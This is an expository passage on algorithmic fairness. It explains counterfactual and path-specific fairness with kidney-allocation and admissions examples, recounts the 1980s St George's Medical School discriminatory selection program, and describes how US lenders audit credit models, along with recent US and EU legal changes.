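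A short lemma makes the definition usable. It shows that a score is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that the excluded feature doesn't cause, such as background factors. Changing a person's race wouldn't change those things, so the score would stay the same. A score can also use something that race does cause, but only if the influence of race cancels out overall.

### Red cars and the learning algorithm

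Kusner and colleagues show such a cancellation with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer knows each driver's race and taste in cars but can't observe aggression. With invented numbers, the causal model might be:

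liking for red = 2 × group + aggression

accident cost = 3 × aggression

Suppose half of all drivers belong to the group and aggression has a variance of 1. If the insurer ignores race and predicts costs from the liking for red alone, the best-fitting weight is 1.5. A driver in the group then pays 3 more than an equally aggressive driver outside it. If the insurer includes race, it gets:

predicted cost = 3 × liking for red − 6 × group

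This equals 3 × aggression for everybody, so the insurer has to use race to be fair. Pope and Sydnor's method, which fits the model with race and then enters the average value of race for everyone, would do worse than deleting race. It would keep the weight of 3 on red and charge drivers in the group 6 more, because it does not correct for race's effect on the taste for red.

Ordinary regression works here only because race affects nothing except the taste in cars. If race also affected accidents, or if red cars were themselves more dangerous, the insurer would need Kusner and colleagues' general algorithm:

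1. For each person in the training data, use the causal model to draw several plausible values of the background factors, given that person's race and other features.
2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from these values and from any observed features that race doesn't cause.
3. For a new person, draw background values in the same way and average the predictions.

The analyst has to supply the causal model and must know each new person's race.

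### Predicting first-year grades

The law school data come from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They include each student's race, sex, earlier grades, score on the law school admission test (LSAT) and first-year average grade. The task was to predict the first-year average from the rest. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected both sets of grades and the LSAT score, so the lemma allowed none of the observed features as inputs.

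"Counterfactual Fairness" therefore builds two fair predictors from background factors. The first assumes that each student has a hidden level of knowledge, which race and sex don't affect. It also assumes that knowledge, race and sex all influence earlier grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. The analyst estimates a student's knowledge and predicts the first-year grade from that alone. For the second predictor, the analyst predicts earlier grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then subtracts these predictions from the student's actual results. The two differences, called residuals, are the only inputs used to predict the first-year grade.

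| Predictor | Inputs | Typical error | Did changing a student's race change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 | Yes |
| Unaware | Grades, LSAT | 0.894 | Yes, but less |
| Fair, knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 | No, by design |
| Fair, residuals | Two residuals | 0.918 | No, by design |

The error is the root mean squared error on students the models had not seen in training. The two fair predictors had errors 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) also reports that fair predictors lose some accuracy on real data, including law school data. The loss may look small here partly because these grades are hard to predict. Silva, one of the four people who devised counterfactual fairness, describes the data as noisy in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*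 (2024).

To test the full and unaware predictors, Kusner and colleagues fitted the causal model that treats knowledge as a hidden variable and used it to simulate students, first with their actual race and sex and then with different ones. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted model linked sex only very weakly to the academic measures. The test assumed the causal graph was right and can't show whether it is. If it is, deleting race was not enough to make the predictions fair.

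### A 70-year-old ahead of a 30-year-old

Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two patients and excludes age from its decision. The 30-year-old expects to live 40 years after a transplant, 2 more than the average for that age. The 70-year-old expects to live 12 years, 3 more than the average for that age. Age affects life expectancy, so a counterfactually fair score can't use life expectancy directly. It can use only the residuals, 2 and 3, and facts that age doesn't affect, such as blood type. If longer survival counts in a patient's favour and those other facts favour neither patient, the 70-year-old ranks first.

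The three steps give the same answer. The older patient's background factor is 3 years, and the average for a 30-year-old is 38 years. Therefore, at 30 she would expect 41 years, one more than her rival. If both were 70, she would expect 12 years and her rival 11.

This is a much stricter exclusion than the British Medical Association's, which lets a hospital consider expected benefit instead of age. Counterfactual fairness also excludes expected benefit to the extent that age affects it. In this case, that means losing 28 years of life, the difference between 40 and 12. A hospital that won't accept that loss has to argue that some of age's influence is legitimate.

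### Choosing which routes to permit

Path-specific versions of the definition allow for this by letting the excluded feature influence the score along some causal routes but not others. Kusner and colleagues give the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women tended to apply to more competitive courses than men. They judge that if applicants chose their courses freely, it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through course choice, but not directly.

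Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) explain the calculation in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* with an imaginary college. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation and their score on the admission test. The college might accept race influencing admission through preparation, but not through the part of the test score that reflects coaching or cultural bias in the test. The analyst changes race only along the unacceptable route, keeps its actual value along the others, and checks whether the chance of admission changes.

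The hospital has a similar choice about age:

| Routes from age to the score that the hospital permits | What the score may use | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | Residual years | The 70-year-old |
| Through life expectancy | Expected years | The 30-year-old |
| Through life expectancy, and directly | Expected years and age | The 30-year-old, by more |

The first row is full counterfactual fairness, the second is close to the British Medical Association's position, and the third leaves room for Persad's view that the young should have priority for their own sake. A hospital could also distinguish more finely between the effects of age. Age makes surgery riskier and leaves a patient fewer years to live even if the surgery goes well, and the hospital could count only the surgical risk. It can use the causal model to work out what follows from each choice, but deciding which routes are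 acceptable is still the original moral question about age.

Race and time on dialysis raise the same question. Suppose late referral by doctors means Black patients have spent an average of 5 years on dialysis and white patients 3. One Black patient has spent 6 years and one white patient 4.5, so their residuals are 1 and 1.5. This case is more complicated because the United States kidney ranking uses dialysis time in two ways. More time on dialysis gives patients priority for waiting, but it also lowers their predicted survival, which can reduce their priority for the best kidneys.

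| Use of dialysis time | First by actual years | First by residuals |
|---|---|---|
| More time earns priority | Black patient | White patient |
| More time loses priority | White patient | Black patient |

Blocking every route from race would protect the Black patient from losing priority because of a late referral, but it would also take away credit for years the patient spent on dialysis. A hospital might reasonably permit the route through waiting and block the one through predicted survival. But if longer dialysis shortens survival, blocking that route means giving some kidneys to people who will have them for less time.

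When the kidney network restored waiting time to Black patients, it effectively made a path-specific correction. It undid only the effect of the race adjustment, which hospitals could calculate from a published formula, and left the effect of late referral, for which no such formula exists.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity means that a score has the same distribution in every group. For example, equal shares of Black and white patients get high scores. An analyst can check this without a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the more elaborate counterfactual fairness adds little to this simple definition.

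They offer proofs that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity and the reverse. A counterfactually fair score depends on background factors, so if those factors are independent of race, the score is too, and demographic parity follows. For the reverse, they take any score that has parity and build a causal model in which the score itself is the background factor. Changing race in that model doesn't change the score, so the score is counterfactually fair in it.

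Silva accepts the first proof for simple cases. The proof fails when the score uses permitted routes. For example, a hospital that counts life expectancy will give younger patients higher scores. The proof can also fail when the score uses a feature that correlates with race but isn't caused by it.

Silva rejects the second proof because calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a real cause of anything. Suppose a hospital scores patients by how far they are above or below the average for their age, and the spread is the same at every age. Old and young patients then have the same distribution of scores, so demographic parity holds. But a 70-year-old who is 3 years above average might not have been 3 years above average at 30. If a person's advantage at one age has a correlation of only 0.5 with their advantage at the other, the best guess is 1.5 years. Her score would probably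 have been different, so it isn't counterfactually fair. The ranking of the two patients above assumed that the advantage carries over completely. With race, nobody can measure the correlation, because nobody can observe the same person both as a Black patient and as a white one.

Rosenblatt and Witter also repeated the law school experiment and added two simple methods that rescale each group's predictions to match the distribution for all students. These methods had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge predictor and 0.908 for the residual predictor. The knowledge predictor passed their statistical test for parity, but the residual predictor clearly failed it.

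That failure matters more than the general claim of equivalence. Kusner and colleagues say in their appendix that a model with simple additive residuals implies demographic parity, and that data can therefore prove such a model wrong. If Rosenblatt and Witter implemented the predictor correctly, the residuals still contained information about race or sex, and the assumed equations were wrong. Silva doubts that they implemented the methods as intended.

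Rosenblatt and Witter also propose that a fair method should keep people within each group in the order the original predictions gave them. In a sample of 40 Black men, the simple methods kept the full model's order, while both fair predictors changed it a great deal. Silva replies that large changes in order are normal with data this noisy. The changes still show that two methods can both satisfy parity yet treat the same person very differently. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes parity, which concerns groups, from counterfactual fairness, which concerns individuals.

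### Can race be a cause?

The calculation changes a person's race and keeps the background factors fixed. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object that this rests on a misunderstanding of what race and sex are. A causal graph of the Berkeley case represents sex as a trait that exists by itself and then causes other things, such as the choice of department.

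Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to religion. Going to Mass on Sundays and believing in the resurrection are part of being Catholic, not effects of it. An analyst who put them in a causal graph could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue and assume that everything else about Catholicism stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the idea of mathematics as a male subject is likewise part of what sex means in our society. Cutting the link between sex and mathematics would change the category of sex, so the analyst would no longer be measuring the effect of the same thing.

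On this view, late referral may be part of what it is to be a Black patient in the United States, in which case there is no definite answer to how long the same patient would have spent on dialysis if white. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the counterfactual model of discrimination altogether in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Kohler-Hausmann argues that identifying discrimination requires both an account of the social practices that make up a category and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices.

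Kusner and colleagues had already addressed an earlier form of this objection, that race and sex can't be causes. They treat an imagined change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible by itself even if nobody could make them all at once. Researchers make one of these changes when they put different names on identical job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. Silva is more impatient, calling the argument an "old favorite zombie" and saying that the complexity of race doesn't prevent us from talking about some aspects of it as causes.

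Perceived race is easier to manipulate than race itself, but its effect includes fewer of the ways race can influence an outcome. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the common practice of equating that effect with disparate treatment. The effect of perceived race is also the wrong quantity for the patient on dialysis, because changing the name on her file today wouldn't undo a late referral years ago.

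The objection also applies to path-specific methods. As an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out, the analyst still switches race at the top of a diagram and then keeps only the effects along routes that count as fair. But the objection is much weaker when the route is narrow. For example, the race adjustment in the kidney formula was a separate term, so hospitals could remove it without imagining a different life for the patient. Imagining a patient's entire medical history as a person of another race is far more doubtful. Users of path-specific methods also already need the moral theory that Kohler-Hausmann demands, since they can't choose the permitted routes without one.

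### The cost of the requirement

Nilforoshan and colleagues accept the causal models for the sake of argument and ask what happens when a college follows them. They simulated 100,000 applicants to an imaginary college whose decision-makers want more graduates and a more diverse student body but disagree about how much each matters. A counterfactually fair policy produced fewer graduates and a less diverse student body than another available policy. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, path-specific rules, which include counterfactual fairness, nearly always have this flaw.

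In their example, the best counterfactually fair policy is a lottery. The college knows only each applicant's race and test score, and race affects test scores by different amounts for different people. The applicant with the highest chance of admission might have had any test score if her race had been different. Counterfactual fairness requires her average chance over all those possible scores to equal her actual chance, which is the maximum. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance being averaged is the maximum, so everyone in the other group must have that chance too. The same reasoning then applies to her own group, so all applicants have the same chance.

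If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race doesn't affect age, it may admit people by age alone. Its attempt to exclude race would then make every decision depend on another commonly excluded feature.

The proof doesn't apply if race changes everyone's test score by the same amount. The example with the two patients made a similar assumption, that being 70 instead of 30 takes 29 years off everyone's life expectancy. The hospital therefore ranked patients instead of holding a lottery. It gave up years of life to treat the ages equally, but among patients of the same age it still favoured those who would live longest. Age surely affects people unevenly, so a real hospital could end up much closer to a lottery.

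Silva replies that counterfactual fairness only filters the information that goes into a prediction. A college can predict grades fairly and then pursue other aims when it makes offers, such as a minimum intake of students from poorer backgrounds. This is a good answer for a college that treats the prediction as one consideration among several, but it helps less where a score directly determines who gets a kidney.

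Silva takes more seriously the related worry that a student whom a fair prediction credits for overcoming a disadvantage may fail at law school, because the disadvantage will often continue there. Silva suggests that institutions should share the consequences of failure, for instance by helping struggling students transfer to a programme that suits them better. A bank could similarly share a borrower's losses, with government support. In kidney allocation, however, no fund can restore the years a 30-year-old loses when a kidney goes to somebody else.

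### Causal graphs that data can't settle

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even data from experiments. The choice between two models that both fit the average at each age can change who gets a kidney. Suppose the 70-year-old's rival is a different 30-year-old, who expects 42 years, or 4 more than average. If age subtracts the same number of years from everyone, the older patient would have expected 41 years at 30, so the younger one comes first. If age instead reduces everyone's expected years by the same proportion, the older patient would have expected 12/9 × 38, or about 51, and she comes first.

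The arrows in a causal model can be as uncertain as its equations. In 1973 Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The gap largely vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The original 1975 analysis found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees.

This conclusion assumes that no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that there might be one, such as an applicant's state of residence. Technical skill could be another. If women applied to an engineering department only when they had excellent skills, while men applied with ordinary ones, equal admission rates would hide a bias against women.

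In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for the six largest departments, allowing for such a factor, and tested whether the data could have arisen without any direct effect of sex on admission. For each department, they calculated what share of all male applicants applied there and got in, did the same for female applicants, and kept the larger share. They then repeated this for rejections. If sex has no direct effect, the two shares they kept for a department can't add up to more than 1.

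None of a million sets of admission rates drawn to fit the data violated this condition. But this doesn't show that the university was fair, because the condition is very easy to meet. Suppose a department attracts 20% of the men and 30% of the women, then admits every woman and no men. Its total is only 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Even discrimination this blatant would pass, since some hidden factor might explain it. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the Berkeley admissions is "undecidable" from the available data.

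One response is to work with many graphs. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs, so Valério and colleagues use software to propose ones that fit the data and are consistent with what experts know. They repeat the fairness audit on each proposed graph and report the range of results. On census data and data from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, they identified well-known biases with high confidence.

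Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate upper and lower limits for the effects instead of single figures. In COMPAS, they found that older age directly lowered the score. Being African American was associated with a higher score, but they class this effect as spurious, meaning that it doesn't come from race influencing the score.

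Ranges help an auditor determine whether a bias exists, but a hospital with one kidney to allocate needs a ranking. If two plausible models put different patients first, someone still has to choose between the models.

### When the label is a moral judgment

Kusner and colleagues separate the outcome they predict from the score they produce, because the outcome itself may reflect discrimination. In another of their examples, a city predicts crime from arrest records, but the police have made more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more. The algorithm fits its score to the arrests using only the background factors.

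If the label is a committee's rating of a patient, race can affect it by changing the patient's medical history and by changing how the committee reacts to the patient. A score based only on factors that race doesn't affect excludes both effects. But it doesn't remove the bias of a committee that gives every drinker a lower rating because its members associate drinking with a racial group. The algorithm would learn that penalty and apply it to whatever part of a patient's drinking the causal model doesn't attribute to race.

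Silva warns against using past human decisions as labels if we believe they were biased, even to produce a fairer version of them. Silva prefers to predict something like performance and then apply an open rule to the prediction. A hospital following this advice would use counterfactual fairness to predict survival and leave the priority given to survival out of the model fitting.

Survey answers avoid some of the problems of past decisions but create a new one. In a balanced survey, the researcher assigns race and years on dialysis to each imaginary patient independently, so race doesn't affect time on dialysis. A model that drops the weight on race is counterfactually fair for these imaginary patients, but it may not be for real patients, whose race did affect how long they spent on dialysis. The causal model therefore has to come from medical records and research on access to care, however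 good the survey is.

The two sources are hard to combine. A respondent who favours someone after six years of dialysis is reacting to all six years. A counterfactually fair score would replace them with a residual of one year, which the respondent never saw and might not think relevant. To find out, a researcher would have to show people both numbers, explain where the other five years came from, and ask which number should count.

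## Medical admissions and bank lending: auditing after the fact

A post-hoc audit is less demanding than counterfactual fairness, which requires a causal model of how race or age shapes a person's life. The auditor needs only a finished model, some cases to run through it, and a way of knowing which group each person belongs to. In 1986 a lecturer at a London medical school did such an audit in a few minutes, using a single applicant. American lenders have tested their models for decades, but the law restricts what they may ask about race and how they may use the answer.

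### A program that copied the selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School interviewed about a quarter of its applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed, so it rejected most applicants on the first reading of their forms. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, helped read the forms. He began writing a program in the 1970s to save time and make selection more consistent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*.

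The program was an early value model, because its labels were the selectors' own judgments. Franglen fitted it by hand, studying how he and his colleagues graded applicants, writing rules that imitated them, and adjusting the rules until the results matched. In 1979 the program and the selectors both graded that year's applicants, and *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports a correlation of 90% to 95% between the two sets of grades. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

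The application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. A non-European name carried a 15-point penalty, and being a woman carried an average penalty of 3 points.

The program's close match with the selectors did not show whether the selectors were fair, but the school's administrators took it as proof that the program could replace them. An official inquiry later estimated that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year lost an interview because of their race or sex. If the number of interviews was fixed, up to 60 other applicants gained one, so the penalties changed at most 120 decisions, or 6%. IEEE Spectrum describes the 1979 result as agreement in 90% to 95% of cases, so the school had accepted disagreement in 5% to 10%. A program without the penalties might have agreed with the selectors only slightly less often, and the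 school would have had no reason to prefer that program.

### How staff exposed the penalties

Several people at the school knew about the penalties before the public did. Staff who reviewed the program noticed that it used names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode*, recalls that a junior administrator, William Evans, also raised the problem in 1984 and that his manager told him to keep it confidential.

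Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, had noticed handwritten numbers on applicants' forms and written to the dean to ask what they meant. In November 1986 he happened to pass an office where Evans was entering applications. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the applicant to a non-white woman and left everything else the same, the score rose to 37. Evans explained that the school would interview the first applicant and reject the second.

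In Collier's account, a high score therefore counted against an applicant, although IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off. The sizes of the penalties agree, since 15 points for race and 3 for sex add up to the whole gap of 18. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse".

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. On 25 February 1988, the commission published its finding that the school was guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, but it did not serve a formal notice ordering the school to stop. The school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), the record of a minister's answer in Parliament. It also offered places to three people it had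 turned down.

The commission criticised staff who had never found out what the program contained, as well as those who knew and didn't report it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection take responsibility for checking such a program and that no one control any stage alone.

### What the written weights proved

An auditor who counted only the students who enrolled could have concluded that St George's had no problem. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London school. Younge (1995) explains part of this in *Figure it out*. Some applicants whom the program had marked down did well in their exams and got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. At St George's, 37% of the non-white students had come in this way, compared with 11% of the white students.

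Collier and Burke had already published an article accusing several other London medical schools of discrimination. At a school where people read the forms, a selector could always attribute a rejection to something else in the file, but at St George's the commission could read the penalty in the program. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system, so the 15-point penalty was also evidence about the selectors. They found the school's relatively good intake figures worrying because other schools might have been doing worse without leaving a record.

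The penalties were easy to find because race had its own entry. If Franglen had given points directly for particular surnames and birthplaces, Collier could not have changed race with one keystroke, and an auditor would have needed to compare results across many applicants.

After the inquiry, the school scrapped the program. This removed the written penalties but did not by itself change the selectors Franglen had copied them from. The school could instead have kept the program and set the penalties for race and sex to zero. Because Franglen had tuned the other rules with race and sex included, the influence of race and sex would have been less likely to shift to other features than if he had left them out from the start, as the New York bail calculation showed.

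The commission also wanted the national application form to include a question about race, because one can't learn much from a school's intake without knowing who applied. Lowry and Macpherson call it ironic that protecting minorities requires identifying them. Universities began monitoring applicants by race in 1990.

### How lenders test their models

For about 50 years, American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate, and for most of that time they have used statistical models to decide who gets credit. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders check those models. Unlike the program at St George's, the models can be compared with an outcome, because they predict whether borrowers will repay. But the tests lenders use examine who gets approved, so a hospital could apply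 most of them to a value model.

Every regulated lender in the study had a team for this work. Reviewers typically start by sorting models by risk, and they test most deeply the models that decide who gets a loan or at what price. They then check the inputs for protected traits, features with no intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and features that correlate strongly with a protected trait. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of features that are forbidden, need further study, or are safe to use.

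For the riskiest models, the team also compares results between groups. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of one group / approval rate of the comparison group

One measure of disparity is the ratio of two groups' approval rates. If a bank approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Another measure divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores, which shows how large the gap is compared with the ordinary differences between people. Black and colleagues found no agreed threshold at which a gap requires action.

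One lender compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and rated the model low-risk if it didn't make the existing gap worse. This test has the same weakness as the 1979 test at St George's, because a model can pass by reproducing past patterns. Default is at least an observed event, but past lending terms can affect it. For example, borrowers who paid higher interest because of discrimination would have found it harder to repay.

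### Estimating race from names and addresses

Outside mortgages, a lender generally may not ask applicants their race, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, lists a few exceptions. One, which the Federal Reserve added in its 2003 rule *Equal Credit Opportunity*, allows a lender to ask in order to test its own compliance.

Lenders seldom use that exception. They usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. The probability that an applicant belongs to a group is proportional to this product:

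P(group, given the surname) × P(living in the neighbourhood, given the group)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the applicant has a 1.2/1.8, or 67%, chance of being Black. An auditor can count this person as two thirds of a Black applicant and one third of a white one. St George's also inferred race from a name and a place, but it did so to mark people down, while lenders do it to check whether a model marks people down.

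Estimates of applicants' race can hide discrimination. Imagine that a bank approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If only 70% of the applicants the auditor counts as Black are Black, and 90% of those counted as white are white, the measured approval rates will be 58% for white applicants and 46% for Black applicants. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79. The estimates can also overstate the racial gap. If people in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood have lower incomes whatever their race, the auditor will count some of its rejected white residents as Black.

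BISG spread after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published a paper showing how to use it. One interviewee said BISG wasn't perfect but gave everyone a method to agree on. Black and colleagues warn that lenders with an accepted way to estimate race have less reason to collect accurate data on it.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

When a test finds a disparity, many lenders look for another model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. Most of those interviewed relied on drop-one analysis, in which the analyst removes one input, refits the model, and checks whether the gap has narrowed. Often it narrows little, because other inputs that correlate with race can take over much of the removed input's influence. One engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer worked.

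A few lenders build thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, then choose the fairest among those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. They use race only to compare finished candidates. Lawyers at one firm were comfortable with this because race did not directly shape any single model.

Many lenders keep race data away from the people who build models. This is meant to keep race out of the models, but it also slows repairs. An engineer said that builders would be told a model had failed and must change, but weren't allowed to see the analysis that showed why. Another lender gives builders an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias, but limits how often they can run it, because a builder who ran it 150 times could infer the hidden data from the results.

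Executives make the final decision, and they can reject a fairer model as too costly and accept the legal risk. Some builders ruled out a model over even a tiny loss of accuracy. One interviewee thought this inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it. A lender can at least estimate in dollars what a fairer model costs, but a hospital with a value model has no such measure.

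Lenders did this work mainly because of bank examiners, who inspect them routinely without waiting for a complaint. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". But inspection didn't guarantee sincere effort. Some teams mostly wrote documents to justify disparities they had no plan to reduce, and one lawyer's bank often skipped statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data. The study may also make compliance look better than it is, because people have reasons to present their own work well and no small lenders were included.

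### May a designer use race to remove its influence?

Disparate-impact law pushes lenders to find and reduce racial gaps, while the ban on disparate treatment makes them wary of using race to do it. The Supreme Court made them warier in 2023, when it ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not give applicants an advantage because of their race. Places were limited, so an advantage for some applicants was a disadvantage for others. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." The Court still let universities consider what applicants write about the effect of race on their own lives, if it shows a quality such as courage or determination. It also recognised that remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law could justify using race.

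The ruling was about choosing between people and did not address the use of race to test or fit a model. On a strict reading, its principle also applies to the people who build models. The industry lawyers in Black and colleagues' study mostly behaved as if any use of race in building a model were forbidden, even to make the model less discriminatory.

Scholars have offered narrower readings of discrimination law. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, which predates the ruling, argues for asking first whether a particular use of race treats anyone worse because of race, and only then whether that treatment is justified. Yang and Dobbie, also writing before the ruling, dispute the view that using race in an algorithm always violates the Constitution. Black and colleagues, writing after it, call the conflict between the two legal duties "perceived" and reject the industry's view that most of the methods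 researchers propose are too risky.

These arguments are most convincing when the finished model ignores the applicant's race. Under Pope and Sydnor's method of averaging race, for example, two applicants who differ only in race get the same score, so nobody receives the kind of advantage the Court condemned. A critic could reply that the analyst chose the method because of its racial effects, and that some applicants will do worse than if the analyst had deleted race. But this reply would also count against deleting race, which is itself a choice made because of race.

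The legal risk grows as race gets closer to the individual decision:

| Use of race | Example | Position among US lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring gaps between groups | BISG estimates | Regulators have accepted it |
| Choosing between finished models | Thousands of candidates | Lawyers at some firms have approved it |
| Fitting a model, then neutralising race | Entering the average value for everyone | Most avoid it |
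| Scoring each person by race | Counterfactually fair scores that need each person's race | Carries the clearest risk of disparate treatment |

The kidney network's correction used each patient's race, as in the last row, but it restored only the waiting time that the patient had lost because of a known formula. This resembles the remedy that the Court recognised, but it is less clear whether it would qualify, because the Court referred to discrimination that broke the law, and doctors had used the formula as accepted medicine.

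### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026, deleted the disparate-impact test from the regulation. The test had been there since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer law organisation NCLC. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims that August, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

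The CFPB's rule does not settle what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself means. Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. Mortgage lenders also remain liable under the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains, so the change mainly affects credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit seeking to overturn the rule, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

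Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers employment, housing and home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule lets a claimant rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require the gap to be large. It argues that lenders would then be safest taking race into account, which federal lending law forbids. No judge had ruled on the claims when the article appeared.

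The association's argument depends on what lenders would do to comply. A bank that picks the fairest of many finished models never considers an individual applicant's race, but one that adjusted individual decisions until the approval rates matched would be much closer to what the association describes.

Lenders may still test their models under the federal changes, but they have much less reason to do so. A lawyer in Black and colleagues' study said that testing without a legal duty can increase a firm's risk, presumably because the results could become evidence against it. Lenders must still avoid disparate treatment, so they have reason to keep checking their inputs for race and obvious proxies, but they have less reason to measure gaps in approvals or look for fairer models.

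### The European permission

The EU's data protection regulation forbids, with exceptions, processing data on racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on that list. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act (2024) adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk AI systems, which include those that decide university admissions or assess a person's creditworthiness.

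The exception applies only when using the data is strictly necessary. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would extend this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use a system someone else built. The amendments would also change "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems. The extension would help a hospital that bought a value model, because the people the hospital scores may differ from those the provider tested the model on. The deletion rule is less helpful, because an auditor checking whether an old bias has returned may need to collect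 the data again.

Permission to hold sensitive data for an audit does not make a particular correction lawful. A provider could meet every condition in Article 10(5) and still break equality law by giving one group extra points.

### What an audit can miss

Auditors find bias only in the features they test. Black and colleagues' interviewees mostly tested for race and sex, although the law protects other traits, including age. One engineer said firms had little interest in testing more because regulators seemed satisfied. Disability was especially hard to study because data was lacking. A hospital that audited its value model in the same way would not learn whether the model was biased by disability or drinking, both of which have influenced people's judgments about patients.

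An audit can also miss a real disparity when a group is small. Suppose a model approves 60% of a large majority and, in the long run, would approve 50% of a minority, but the minority has only 40 applicants. By chance, its observed approval rate will typically differ from 50% by about eight percentage points. A standard significance test would detect the real gap only about a quarter of the time. With 4,000 applicants, it would almost always detect the gap. When an audit finds no significant difference for a small group, the reason may therefore be only that there were too few people to tell.

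Testing more groups makes false alarms more likely. One engineer described having to work across a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups. If an auditor ran 14 independent tests on a fair model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 51%. Fixing a real gap for one group can also widen the gap for another.

Some harm happens before there is a decision to audit. If a bank avoids advertising in Black neighbourhoods, people there may never apply, and approval rates won't show their absence. The CFPB's 2026 rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants.

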